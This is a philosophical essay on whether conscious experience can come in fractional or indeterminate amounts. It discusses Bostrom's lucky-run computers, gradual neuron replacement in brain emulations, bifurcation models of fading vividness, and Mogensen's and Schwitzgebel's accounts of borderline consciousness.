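Suppose two brains are identical down to the last atom, and both are in pain. Bostrom asks how many pains there are. He calls the view that there are two Duplication, and the view that there is only one, with two physical bases, Unification. The question is about the number of experiences, not the number of people, since one person might have two experiences or two people might share one.

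Bostrom defends Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. Torture would add none either if it put the victim's brain in a state that another brain was already in. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks likely, chance processes would produce every possible brain state somewhere. Every possible pain would then exist whatever we did, so under Unification nobody could cause or prevent any.

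He also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. Suppose the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. In a universe large enough to contain every possible human experience, nearly everyone who measures it will read 2.7, and a few will read 3.1 because something went wrong, so reading 2.7 is evidence that the temperature is 2.7. But if identical experiences were a single experience, there would be exactly one of each possible kind, whatever the temperature was. Readings of 3.1 would then be as common as readings of 2.7, and a reading would not be evidence of the temperature.

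Bostrom adds that Unification is odd in itself. It implies that your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, because it had entered a state that no other brain in the universe was ever in, and stop at 10:34. He allows that its defenders could look for other ways around these results. The argument from observation is probably the hardest to avoid, because it doesn't depend on a moral judgment.

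Zuboff (1990) defends the opposite view in *One Self*. He imagines your brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other, both receiving the same stimulation. A scientist swaps matching quarters of the two brains, one at a time, until all the material has changed places. You don't seem to move to the other end of the table at any stage. But the result is the same as if the scientist had exchanged the two brains whole, in which case you would have moved. Zuboff finds it implausible that how the swap was done could matter so much, and concludes that there was only ever one experience, in both places at once. He compares the experience to a novel, which is still one novel when a shop has two copies.

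Bostrom replies that the swap does not undermine Duplication, because at every moment there are two lumps of brain matter, each with an experience, whichever we call the original. This seems right, since Zuboff's case raises a puzzle about which experience is yours but gives little reason to think there is only one.

### Cutting a computer in half

If copying a brain adds a stream of experience, the new stream should appear at some point in the copying. To find that point, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would have experience, and imagines one made of copper wires. Someone slides a sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and gate and then pulls the halves apart. Bostrom thinks the second stream appears when the insulation goes in. Before that, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would flow around it through the lower half. Afterward,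 each half would respond to its own inputs.

An experimenter could add the insulation one component at a time. Doubling a single gate and rejoining the wires before the next gate adds no experience, because one gate computes far too little to have any. As the separate stretches get longer, larger fragments of the experience exist twice. Each fragment is either fully doubled or not doubled at all, so only the extent of the second stream grows.

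Alternatively, the sheet could be inserted everywhere at once but leak, so that a signal has some chance of crossing it at any moment. Suppose the sheet is very leaky, but no signal happens to cross it on one run. The halves have behaved like two computers, but only by luck. Bostrom suggests that a system needs some reliability to count as carrying out a computation. Since reliability comes in degrees, the doubling might too, and there could be, for example, 1.78 streams of experience.

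### Three kinds of lucky run

A single computer raises the same problem if its parts are unreliable. Bostrom considers an AND gate, which should output 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. His gate follows this rule 95% of the time and otherwise gives a random output. A computer made of such gates would almost always go wrong on a long program, but with extraordinary luck it could go through exactly the same states as a reliable one. Bostrom describes three ways this could happen:

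- No part fails. Each gate has a reliable core fitted with a chance device, and on this run no device disables its core.
- Some parts fail but give the right output anyway. The chance device disables the core and then happens to produce what the core would have produced.
- The parts are probabilistic by nature, and on this run every gate happens to respond correctly.

Bostrom judges that the computer carries out the program when no part fails, because every gate has the right disposition and exercises it. When a disabled gate gives the right output by accident, the computer only mimics the program, because that gate's disposition was switched off. Bostrom takes this criterion from the philosopher Colin Klein, whose *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* responds to the worry that experience depends on what a system does, while computation depends on its structure,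 including parts that stay idle.

Bostrom treats these two cases separately, but a long lucky run would almost certainly contain both. If the random output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, his gate is right 97.5% of the time, 95% because the core works and 2.5% by accident. So about 2.6% of its correct outputs are accidents (0.025/0.975), or roughly 26,000 in a run of a million correct operations. It is hard to believe that one accident among a million operations would leave the computer with no experience at all. If one accident wouldn't do that, the number or location of the accidents must matter, and gates with reliable cores also lead to intermediate cases.

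### From reliable parts to pure chance

Bostrom rests his main argument on gates that are probabilistic by nature. His example gives each output with the following probabilities.

| Inputs | Probability of output 0 | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Imagine a series of computers in which a gate's chance of responding correctly falls from 1, through 0.99, to 0.5, where its output has nothing to do with its inputs. For each computer, consider a run on which every gate happens to respond correctly. The computer with perfect gates carries out the program and has the experience. Computers very near it in the series must do so too, since the parts of real computers aren't perfectly reliable either. The computer with random gates doesn't carry out any program, even if its outputs happen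 to match.

Bostrom then argues that a computer of intermediate reliability can't have just some fragments of the experience, because all its gates are equally unreliable and there is no reason for one fragment to be present rather than another. He also finds it implausible that the whole experience disappears at an exact level of unreliability. He concludes that experience comes in degrees that don't affect its character, and he suggests thinking of them as amounts, so that such a computer might have 0.85 of a stream of experience. On this view, a pain that drops from 1 unit to 0.3 feels the same, but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when one subject has it than when two do.

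People sometimes defend sharp changes by pointing out that brains have thresholds. *Mind is uncountable*, an online essay, argues that cutting a brain in two, one fiber at a time, must produce an in-between number of experiences, because tiny physical changes should have tiny mental effects. A commenter replied that removing atoms from a neuron one by one would usually change nothing important until the neuron failed to fire, and after that the difference could be arbitrarily large. This is a fair objection to the essay, but it doesn't affect Bostrom's lucky runs. In those runs, every gate gives the output that a perfect gate would have given, so no part crosses a threshold and only the probabilities differ.

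But if only the probabilities differ, the experience may be the same. Someone who thinks that experience depends only on what actually happens, and that a recording of brain activity could have experience, would say that every run in which the gates happen to give the right outputs has a full stream of experience, even if the gates are random. Bostrom excludes this by assuming that a chance pattern doesn't carry out a program. That assumption is reasonable, but Bishop and Chalmers disagree about it, and Bostrom's argument can't persuade anyone who rejects it.

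Bostrom also doesn't explain why the experience of the computer in the middle couldn't be duller throughout. He explains only why it doesn't have some fragments of experience and lack others. If experience depends on dispositions, unreliable gates might produce an experience of tepid pink instead of a smaller amount of bright red experience. Chalmers's premise about introspection doesn't rule this out, because it covers only unimpaired subjects, and a computer that gets through a program by luck isn't one. Bostrom can say that the run goes through the same states as before, and that these states determine the character of the experience while reliability determines its amount. That division is natural, but it is an extra assumption.

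### Why Joe would have nothing to notice

Bostrom uses fractional experience to reinterpret the case of Joe, whose brain is half silicon. As chips replace his neurons, the amount of his experience could fall while he continues to see bright red. Joe would then be right when he says that the uniforms are bright red to him. Chalmers's case against fading depends on Joe being wrong about nearly everything he experiences, but on Bostrom's account he isn't wrong about any of it. Joe also wouldn't feel the mounting horror that Searle describes, because that would be a new experience rather than a smaller amount of the old one.

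Joe couldn't notice that he has less experience, because nobody could notice this sort of change. If someone built a second brain that ran exactly in step with Dave's, Duplication implies that there would be twice as much experience, yet neither brain would contain any sign of the other. Even perfect introspection doesn't detect the amount of experience, so Joe's failure to detect it is no evidence that his introspection is faulty.

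Bostrom claims only to have undermined one argument for Chalmers's principle, and says the principle may well be plausible on other grounds. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively accept that sufficiently accurate brain emulations would be conscious. They also list how robustly a system carries out a computation as one factor that could affect its quantity of experience.

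Bostrom arrived at fractional amounts of experience by considering computers with unreliable parts, but Joe's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replace, so unreliability gives no reason for the amount of his experience to fall. Someone who thinks that experience requires living tissue could say that its amount falls with the share of tissue left, but Bostrom doesn't argue for that theory. Making Dave's emulation noisier step by step does introduce the unreliability that Bostrom's argument needs.

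It is hard to tell from ordinary cases whether the amount of experience changes. Bostrom considers falling asleep, going under anesthesia and the development of infants, and points out that the character of experience changes in all of them. Awareness becomes fragmentary, and the fragments become briefer and rarer. The amount of each particular experience might fall as well, but we have no way to separate that from the change in character.

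### Mogensen's dilemma

Mogensen objects that describing Joe isn't enough, because the series continues past him to Robot. If reducing the amount of experience always preserves its character, Robot has Dave's vivid experience too, and Chalmers is right. If it preserves the character only until the last step, vivid experience disappears at that step. Bostrom doesn't dispute Chalmers's view that such a sudden disappearance is implausible.

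Bostrom could answer that the amount of experience falls continuously to zero. The last system then isn't conscious, because it has no experience whose character could be preserved. The last step needn't be large. If each of 1,000 steps removes the same amount, the last one removes a thousandth of a stream, as every earlier step did.

This answer meets Chalmers's main objection to sudden disappearance, which is that it would require a break in the laws of nature. In a footnote on a different proposal, Mogensen takes Chalmers's point to be that one magnitude normally depends continuously on another. An amount of experience that falls steadily with reliability fits that pattern. Bostrom compares amounts of experience to the lengths of sticks. A brown stick shortened shaving by shaving stays brown until there is no stick left, and nobody thinks that its color has disappeared mysteriously.

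The comparison works only if 0.001 of a stream is nearly nothing. Bostrom explains amounts of experience by comparing one subject with two, but when two subjects become one, somebody still has the experience. The change from one subject to none seems all-or-nothing, and we have no familiar examples of an amount in between. Anyone who thinks a system either has experience or doesn't will say that a thousandth of Dave's headache is still a throbbing headache for someone and that the last step ends it, and so still faces Mogensen's dilemma.

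Bostrom also has to accept that if a computer's almost random gates all happen to give the right outputs, it experiences the whole basketball game, in full color and with the headache, though the amount of experience is tiny. This is strange, but less so than it first seems, because such runs would almost never happen.

The dilemma is harder to escape for the original series from Dave to Robot. An unreliable gate has a natural zero, the point where its output no longer depends on its inputs. Robot's gates are fully reliable, so Bostrom's argument provides no reason why Robot's amount of experience should be zero. Explaining that would require a further theory of why silicon doesn't contribute to the amount.

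### What could fix the fraction

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, defend the broader claim that the number of conscious subjects, meaning bundles of experiences had together, needn't be a definite whole number. They argue that on most scientific theories, experience depends on something that can be partly present. For example, a system might broadcast information to only 85% of the processes that could use it. It would be surprising if something that comes in degrees always produced an exact number of subjects.

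Like Mogensen, they distinguish an intermediate number, such as exactly 0.3589, from an indeterminate one. They argue only that at least one of these occurs, and report that other philosophers are more skeptical about fractions than about indeterminacy. They know of no well-developed naturalistic argument against fractions, but concede that it isn't obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction.

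Bostrom's conditions on the amount of experience allow more than one measure. He requires the amount to be 1 for perfect gates, 0 for random ones, and to vary smoothly in between. One measure that does this is the chance of a right output minus the chance of a wrong one, 1 − 2ε, where ε is a gate's chance of error. Another is the effective information of a line that copies one bit. At ε = 0.075, the first is 0.85 and the second is 0.62, and Bostrom gives no reason to prefer either. A third candidate is the chance of completing the whole run without an error, but it would make the amount practically zero for any long computation with gates like these.

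Even a theory that says what experience consists in may not settle what number to give an intermediate case. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine that a broadcasting system of size 1,000 gives no subject, one of size 2,000 gives exactly one, and all sizes in between are intermediate. If the number of subjects grows in proportion to size, a system of size 1,500 gives half a subject. If it grows with the logarithm of size, the same system gives 0.58 of a subject. There may be a correct formula, but because nobody knows which one it is, a figure like 0.85 is only an illustration.

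Schwitzgebel and Nelson also address the feeling that half an experience is inconceivable. Any faint experience we imagine is still wholly an experience, so we never seem to reach an in-between case. They reply that we are trying to imagine a single definite experience for a system that doesn't have one. This may be a good defense of in-between cases in general, but it is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's version. He holds that 0.85 of Dave's stream has a definite character, the same as that of the whole stream. If Schwitzgebel and Nelson are right about in-between subjects, the character of the experience doesn't stay the same as its amount falls.

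Bostrom also considers the possibility that, in the middle of his series, it is indeterminate whether the computer carries out the program. He replies that fractions might then refine our concept of a mind, letting us state definite truths that the old concept is not precise enough to express. Whether we speak of fractions or of indeterminacy would then depend partly on which concept we use.

### If identical runs do not add up

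Bostrom's account of having less of an experience relies on Duplication, and some people don't share his confidence in it. Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, imagines that we live in a simulation with 100 identical copies and the organization running them is short of money. It can keep one copy and shut down the rest, or accept a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, so the choices are equally good if the value of copies simply adds up. Dai would rather keep one copy for certain, and guesses that most people would too.

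People may have this preference because they think the copies share a single experience, because they think there are 100 experiences but the extra ones are worth less, or just because they dislike risk. In the comments, Dai asks which of the first two explanations is right. Only the first would make the preference evidence against Duplication, and that evidence would be weak, since our intuitions developed in a world without copied minds.

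*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes another reason to ignore copies: the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined, so it can't matter. Bostrom's leaky insulation may mean that the box doesn't contain a whole number of computers, but this doesn't show that the number is undefined. It could be 1.78, which would be as well defined as a length.

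Bostrom argues that rejecting Duplication wouldn't eliminate fractional amounts of experience, because a single unreliable computer raises the question without any copies. He is right that the question arises, since even if an experience is like a novel, we must decide whether a badly smudged copy still counts as a copy. Zuboff says that we can divide a brain into fractions but never a subject or an experience, so he would presumably answer that a lucky run either contains the experience or doesn't. He would then need either the sharp cutoff that Bostrom finds implausible or a range of cases where it is indeterminate whether the experience occurs.

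Bostrom's answer is harder to defend without Duplication. He explains 0.3 of a pain by comparing it to the difference between one subject in pain and two. Under Unification, two identical subjects share one pain, so there is no such difference and the explanation fails. Two lucky runs with 0.85 of a stream each would contain 1.7 streams under Duplication, but under Unification the total could hardly exceed one. If a perfectly reliable run of the same program existed anywhere in the universe, the unreliable runs would add nothing to that total.

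### Which parts have to be reliable

Bostrom doesn't discuss redundancy, and his computers have none, so a single wrong output can ruin a run. Dave's emulation might instead carry each signal on a bundle of many lines and correct errors by majority vote. Applying Bostrom's argument to it then requires choosing between the reliability of a single gate and that of the majority. With a gate error of 0.1, the margin for a single gate is 0.8, which suggests 0.8 of a stream of experience, but the majority in a large bundle is practically always right, which suggests a whole stream.

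Counting at the level of the bundle seems more plausible. At this error rate, about 15% of the lines are wrong at any moment, so the individual gates almost never go through the states of a reliable computer. If the amount of experience depended on the gates going through those states, the emulation would have none, even though it answers every question as Dave would. Judged by the majority value in each bundle, the emulation carries out its program on every run, and not by luck.

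Dave's brain supports the same conclusion. His synapses fail so often that if the amount of experience depended on the reliability of each synapse, he might have far less than a whole stream, and an emulation with perfect synapses would have more experience than he does. We could avoid giving Dave a fraction of a stream by defining his amount as 1, but then the perfect emulation would have more than one stream without containing a second copy of anything. A simpler view is that the reliability of the whole process counts, however the parts achieve it.

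If this is right, the amount of Dave's headache stays the same as the noise rises, and falls only when redundancy fails. At a noise level where the majority is right only three times in four, the margin is one half, and a run that produced the right output might have about half a stream of experience. Fractional experience would then occur mainly where behavior breaks down, which is compatible with the view that experience stays constant until that point.

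Bostrom's argument is harder to apply to noise in software. He keeps the program fixed and makes the hardware unreliable, whereas a designer who adds noise to simulated neurons changes the program and leaves the hardware reliable. The chips then fully carry out the program for a noisier Dave on every run, in the sense that matters to Bostrom, whatever the noise happens to do. His argument implies a fractional amount of experience only if the reliability of the simulated neurons matters, rather than that of the chips. Someone who thinks experience depends on the emulation's organization can accept that assumption, but it is not part of Bostrom's argument.

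### Parts that are simpler but fully reliable

Bostrom's argument is even harder to apply to coarse-graining. A coarse emulation can have perfectly reliable parts, like the 8-bit neuron that never fires. It fails in the same way every time. The emulation fully carries out some program, but it is unclear whether that program has Dave's experience.

Bostrom's argument about unreliable gates does not carry over to a series of programs ordered from finest to coarsest. It is still implausible that one small simplification would remove all the experience. But with unreliable gates, Bostrom could also argue that only the amount of experience was left to vary, whereas in a coarser emulation its character and extent can vary too. Merging clusters in the auditory regions affects some parts of the emulation and not others, so fragments of experience could disappear. The emulation's states change as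 well, so its experience could become duller. We therefore don't have to suppose that the amount of experience changes.

Bostrom's wire example suggests that merging parts that do the same job doesn't reduce the amount of experience, even though it removes duplicates. Doubling each gate and rejoining the outputs doesn't double the experience, so replacing the two gates with one shouldn't halve it. By the same reasoning, a single unit could replace a cluster of similar neurons without reducing the amount of experience, as long as it was as reliable as the cluster. The amount would fall only if the emulation had contained separate copies of long stretches of Dave's processing, each able to run on its own.

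Random rounding combines coarseness with noise. It makes the 8-bit neuron fire again, but it also makes each new voltage partly a matter of chance. If the amount of experience depended on how predictable each simulated part was, this repair would reduce it, and the emulation with dead neurons would be more likely to have the full amount of whatever experience its program produces. That is hard to believe, which is another reason to look for reliability in what the neurons do together.

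## Testing whether experience vanishes at one step or at no definite step

Anyone who finds fractions of a stream of experience unintelligible will say that each emulation in Dave's series either has some experience or has none. The first has some and the last has none, so it seems that one emulation must be the last to have any, and that the next, one small simplification later, has none. The way to avoid this conclusion without fractions is to say that, for some stretch of the series, there is no fact about whether experience is present.

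### The case against a sudden end

Chalmers rejects sudden disappearance mainly because it would require a discontinuity in the laws of nature. He adds that switching between a single neuron and its chip could then turn all of Dave's experience on and off. If the experimenter replaced that neuron in smaller pieces, swapping a few molecules could end all of his experience. Any point chosen for the loss, such as when half or a quarter of the neurons remain, would also be arbitrary.

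The sudden loss of experience at one step may be less strange than it sounds. Mogensen points out that some researchers take seriously the idea that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. People wouldn't notice the gaps because they would have no experience during them. But this doesn't explain why the presence of experience should depend on one neuron.

Some steps in a degradation series matter more than others. With a steady input, the model neuron fires if its voltage is represented with 11 bits but never fires with 10. A defender of sudden disappearance could hope to find a step that matters as much for the whole mind. But the designer can divide such a step by changing one neuron at a time, and it is hard to believe that changing any single neuron would end all of Dave's experience.

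This reasoning resembles the paradox of the heap. The matching argument about Dave would need to assume at every step that if this system has experience, so does the next. Chalmers is right that his argument doesn't work this way, since he allows that replacing one neuron might end an experience that was already very faint.

In a degradation series, premises of this kind lead to the absurd conclusion that the scrambled program at the end has experience, so at least one of them must be less than fully true. Epistemicists, who treat vagueness as a kind of ignorance, hold that exactly one premise is false and that we can't find out which. Others hold that no particular premise is false, though some are not quite true.

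### A vividness that tips over

Smooth laws can still have abrupt results. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, imagine that the vividness of a person's experience, H, changes over time by the rule

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L stands for the amount of working brain. L can be negative, so it must measure the number of active neurons from some reference level instead of counting them from zero.

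Vividness is steady when the right-hand side equals zero. One solution is H = 0, which means no experience. To find the others, divide by H, which leaves L + H² − H⁴ = 0. This is a quadratic equation in H², with the solutions

H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2

The plus sign gives a stable state, to which vividness returns after a small disturbance. The minus sign gives a threshold, which exists only when L is between −1/4 and 0. Vividness that starts above the threshold settles at the stable state, and vividness that starts below it dies away.

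| L | Stable vividness above zero | Threshold | Is zero stable too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | none | no |
| 0 | 1 | none | no |
| −0.1 | 0.94 | 0.34 | yes |
| −0.2 | 0.85 | 0.53 | yes |
| −0.24 | 0.77 | 0.63 | yes |
| below −0.25 | none | none | yes |

As L falls from 2 to −1/4, vividness declines from 1.41 to 0.71. At −1/4, the stable state and the threshold meet. Below that, the square root has no real value, so zero is the only steady state left, and losing one more neuron drops the person's vividness from a steady 0.71 to zero. In the voting model, by contrast, the steady margin shrinks all the way to zero as the noise rises.

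Sebastián and Martínez grant that nothing governed by a continuous equation jumps from one moment to the next. But they argue that we usually care more about the states where a system spends most of its time, and that these can change abruptly after a tiny underlying change. They think Chalmers overlooks this.

Between −1/4 and 0, vividness also depends on history. Suppose one designer degrades a running emulation until L is −0.1, and another builds the same emulation up from a silent one. Vividness settles at 0.94 in the first emulation and stays at zero in the second. If vividness depends on the program's current state, the two emulations must be in different states, and a tester could look for the difference. If vividness doesn't depend on the current state, two copies of one program could do exactly the same things while only one had any experience, which Chalmers's principle rules out.

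Noise could end experience early. At L = −0.24, a disturbance that lowers vividness by 0.15 pushes it below the threshold, while at L = −0.1 the drop would have to be more than 0.6. So if a designer ran a noisy series many times, experience might end at a different emulation each time, usually somewhat before the stable state disappears.

Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this one. He also points out that H still passes through every value on its way down, and that the equation alone doesn't tell us whether this happens quickly. He is right about the speed, which depends on L. At L = −0.26, vividness takes about 22 units of time to fall from 0.77 to 0.5, but at L = −0.2501 it takes about 300, because it lingers near the state that has just disappeared. The equation also doesn't set the length of a unit, which could be a millisecond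 or a month. Strictly, H only approaches zero and never reaches it.

The set of stable values of H does change abruptly. Mogensen replies that stability arguably isn't a magnitude, so the abrupt change is no exception to the rule that one magnitude depends continuously on another. One also can't claim that experience requires a stable value of H, because any vividness above zero is already experience.

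Another weakness of the model as an answer to Chalmers is that half of the vividness at L = 2 has gone before the sudden drop begins. If the person still talked and reasoned as before, they would already be much like Joe. Still, the model shows that looking for a sharp end isn't foolish, and a series that changes how an emulation works is a more natural place to look than a series that changes only what the emulation is made of.

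### Words that people see fully or not at all

Some evidence for abrupt changes in experience comes from the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, Sergent and Dehaene (2004) asked participants to rate the visibility of a target word on a continuous scale. The ratings clustered at the two ends, whereas many would have fallen in the middle if the word had become gradually less visible. Participants either identified a word as well as they would have outside the blink or didn't detect it. The researchers suggest that neural activity settles at random into one of two states.

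In later experiments, participants often saw a colored item briefly and then picked its color on a wheel. Most answers landed near the right color, but some were far off. Many researchers counted the far-off answers as guesses by people who had seen nothing, and used the spread of the others to measure how precisely people saw. A 2014 study applied this analysis to the attentional blink and found that guesses became more common during the blink while precision stayed the same, which suggests that people either saw the color or missed it entirely.

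Cohen, Keefe and Brady (2023), in *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum*, explain the same answers without assuming any total failures. In their model, seeing purple boosts the signal for every color on the wheel according to how much it looks like purple. Blue gets some of the boost and yellow hardly any. The model then adds random noise to each signal, and the person reports the color with the highest total. Beyond a certain distance, all colors look about equally unlike purple, so when the boost is weak, noise can give any of them the highest total. The answer then looks like a blind guess even though the person registered something. The model has one adjustable number, the strength of the signal.

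This model did better than models with all-or-none failures on data from 112 adults in four kinds of experiment, including the attentional blink. The data for 97 of the participants came from earlier studies, some of which had concluded that awareness is all-or-none. Cohen and colleagues infer that awareness comes in degrees.

Their result weakens the case for all-or-none perception but doesn't rule it out. They didn't reanalyze the ratings of words, and recognizing a word may be more all-or-none than seeing a shade. A graded signal also needn't produce graded experience, since its strength could vary among trials on which the person experienced nothing.

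Either way, these experiments are weak evidence about Dave's emulation. Participants who missed a word were still conscious and still had the rest of their experience. The experimenters also varied only what people saw, whereas a degradation series changes the emulation itself, including whatever makes perception change sharply. If the sharp change depends on activity reverberating in feedback loops, as Sergent and Dehaene suppose, then replacing the loops with a one-way calculation might make the change gradual.

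The word experiment suggests that experience in a noisy emulation could be all-or-nothing on each run and still vanish at no definite step in the series. A word can be either fully visible or invisible on each trial while the share of trials on which people see it varies smoothly. Similarly, each emulation in the series might have all of Dave's experience on some runs and none on others, with the share of runs that have it falling gradually from 100% to zero.

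### A sharp border on a graded basis

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, offers a more general argument against sharp borders. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or a sharp line separates conscious systems from the rest, or some systems are in between. He finds the first two options hard to believe, and adds that accepting one of them may still leave us with the choice between the last two. If every electron is conscious, we still have to ask which collections of electrons are conscious as wholes. Even if Dave's emulation consisted of conscious particles throughout the series, we would still have to ask when it stopped having an experience of its own.

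Schwitzgebel argues against a sharp line on the grounds that most scientific theories tie experience to something that comes in degrees, a point he also makes with Nelson. No broadcasting theory, for example, gives an exact number of processes that must receive the information before experience begins. Baldness similarly depends on how much hair a man has, and nobody thinks that losing one particular hair makes him bald.

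A defender of a sharp line might compare experience to water, which cools steadily and then freezes. Schwitzgebel replies that even freezing takes time, and the water is partly ice along the way. Freezing also changes many properties together, so that we can cut a block out of ice or rest a coin on it. If experience always began and ended like that, memory, attention and planning should change along with it, but he finds no such general change in people falling asleep or going under anesthesia, in infants, or across the animal kingdom. The defender could say that experience switches on and off while everything else stays nearly the same, but then experience would have little to do with how we think and act.

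Li, Ilina and colleagues (2025), in *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*, tracked the brain's electrical activity as people fell asleep and found that the brain tips from wakefulness into sleep through a bifurcation. But people can dream while asleep, so this transition doesn't mark where experience ends. Falling asleep also changes what a person can do, so the finding doesn't support the idea that experience could vanish while functioning stays the same.

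The point where behavior breaks down is the best candidate for a sharp line between experience and its absence in Dave's series. But with small enough steps, even a steep breakdown includes emulations that work some of the time, and we would still have to ask whether experience vanishes at one definite step among them.

Perhaps only a tiny remnant of experience disappears at the last step. Schwitzgebel compares this view to the difference between having one cent and having no money. He imagines a visual field that shrinks to a gray dot and then disappears. But he struggles to find an animal with so little experience. A lizard has complex vision, so if it has any visual experience, it probably experiences much more than a dot. Ants and snails raise the same problem.

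A designer can build systems simpler than any animal, but this may not help us find a stage with only a dot of experience left. If Dave's emulation still has enough machinery for broadcasting or self-monitoring, it presumably has more than a dot. If it has lost that machinery, most theories imply that it has no experience. Such a stage makes sense mainly if very simple systems have very simple experiences, and then it may come long after the emulation has stopped being anything we would call a mind.

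### Whether we can make sense of an in-between case

The usual objection to borderline experience, as to half an experience, is that we can't imagine it. Schwitzgebel again replies that the demand to imagine it is paradoxical, since there is nothing definite to imagine. Our failure to imagine borderline experience doesn't show that there is none, just as our inability to count 3i sheep doesn't show that there are no imaginary numbers.

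Jonathan Simon developed the objection in 2017. He holds that if "conscious" is vague, it must be possible to describe a borderline case so that any competent speaker can see why it is borderline. He thinks a description of physical structure can't do this, because it leaves open whether the system has experience. Familiar examples, such as falling asleep or listening to a sound grow quieter, are compatible with a hidden sharp cutoff.

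Simon would presumably say the same about Dave's series. We could know every detail of the five-hundredth emulation and still wonder whether it definitely had experience. Schwitzgebel answers that this shows only the limits of our concept. In the year 1500, people used the words "gold" and "alive" successfully without knowing what gold or life was. They might well have thought that gold shades into lead and that life has a sharp border, and they would have been wrong about both. This is a good reply to the claim that borderline experience is impossible, but the positive case for borderline experience still rests entirely on the argument that experience has a graded basis.

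A related worry is that all definitely conscious states are equally conscious, so none is closer to the border than another. With baldness, we can see which of two men has less hair. Schwitzgebel suggests that experience may be more like being a vehicle. Trucks and bicycles are equally clear cases, but cardboard used as a sled is borderline. Alternatively, less vivid or less accessible experiences may be closer to the border.

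Michael Tye (2021) argues that experience must be vague if it depends on brain states, but also that it can't be vague because we can't conceive of borderline cases. To reconcile these claims, he proposes that all matter has a sharply defined ingredient of consciousness, and that an animal is conscious when matter with this ingredient is arranged in the right way, which can be vague. Schwitzgebel objects that this adds a new basic property to nature just to pass a conceivability test that we should reject anyway. The proposal would change little for Dave's emulation, because the ingredient would be there throughout and the point at which the arrangement stopped being right would still be vague.

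A degraded emulation could be a borderline case in another way. The philosopher David Papineau thinks that "conscious" may not pick out a single physical property. He compares it to a word for whale oil in a community that starts using a petroleum product that looks and works the same. Earlier usage may not settle whether the word applies to the new product. Similarly, a designer might remove all the feedback from Dave's visual model but still broadcast its results. If "conscious" could equally well refer to feedback or to broadcasting, there may be no answer to whether the emulation consciously sees, even though all the feedback is gone. Schwitzgebel is less sure that this kind of indeterminacy exists, because he thinks "conscious" refers to one obvious property that all our clear examples share.

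### A bronze that turns to gold

Mogensen uses vagueness to defend the view that experience requires a brain. Suppose that Dave's experience of the game is a certain overall pattern of brain activity. Replacing neurons with chips preserves the pattern, but as the chips accumulate, it becomes unclear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity, because there is no exact share of living tissue at which something starts to count as a brain.

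He compares Dave to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle is on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anybody else, because the form stays the same. Likewise, Joe never has a paler experience, because his overall pattern is still Dave's. Joe either has the vivid experience or has none, and in the middle of the series it is indeterminate which.

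A toy example shows how this avoids a sudden end. Suppose the series has 1,000 systems, and our use of the word "brain" allows us to draw the line after any system from the 401st to the 600th, which gives 200 acceptable lines. On one common account of vagueness, a statement is true if every acceptable line makes it true and false if none does. We can define its degree of truth as the share of acceptable lines that make it true.

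| Statement | True on how many of the 200 lines | Degree of truth |
|---|---|---|
| System 300 has Dave's experience | 200 | 1 |
| System 450 has it | 151 | 0.755 |
| System 550 has it | 51 | 0.255 |
| System 450 has it and system 451 doesn't | 1 | 0.005 |
| System 700 has it | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can truly say that the experience ends at any particular step. The degree to which it is true that experience is present falls by only 0.005 at each step. Unlike Bostrom's fractions, this degree of truth doesn't measure how much experience there is.

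Joe also no longer conflicts with Chalmers's premise about introspection, because no system in the series is truly a conscious being that is wrong about its experience. Joe may insist that he is definitely conscious when he isn't. Mogensen replies that this breaks no regularity we have observed, because we have no agreed examples of beings in between.

The account has the awkward consequence that there is a last system to have Dave's experience, but it isn't true of any particular system that it is the last. This follows because every way of drawing the line makes some system the last. The toy example also has sharp boundaries around its indeterminate cases. If system 402 is the first of them, we can ask why the indeterminacy starts there, and a real account would have to make that boundary vague as well.

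### The ever-fainter sentence

Mogensen argues that a sudden end to experience needn't be mysterious. He imagines writing over and over down a page that a person named Teru is wearing bright yellow socks, pressing more lightly on the pencil each time until he leaves no mark. The writing fades gradually, but the faintest legible line still describes socks as bright as those in the first, and the next line describes nothing.

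He suggests that an experience could be like the writing. Joe's experience of bright red uniforms could weaken as an experience while still representing the same bright red. When we try to examine our own experience, we mostly attend to what it represents, such as the blue of the sky. So Joe could easily miss the weakening and still be right about everything his experience represents. Eventually a small change would leave nothing to represent the scene, and it would go from vivid to absent in one step.

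The comparison makes such an end easier to understand, but it is less clear what a weakened experience would be. Faint writing looks faint to anyone who sees it. If the experience seems no different to Joe, calling it faint may just mean that its physical basis has changed. That may be enough for Mogensen, who wants only to show that the loss of a vivid experience could depend on a minor change without being arbitrary.

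### Replacing the visual neurons first

The order of replacement creates a problem for this account. Suppose the experimenter replaces all of Dave's visual neurons and no others. If experience is brain activity, it might seem that Joe has every kind of experience except sight. He would then be definitely conscious, definitely blind and unaware of his blindness, so Chalmers's objection would apply again.

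To block this, Mogensen relies on holism, the view that the parts of a person's experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On this view, the activity behind Joe's hearing produces an experience of sound only as part of an overall pattern that includes activity in the silicon visual regions. If it is indeterminate whether that whole pattern is brain activity, it is also indeterminate whether Joe hears anything.

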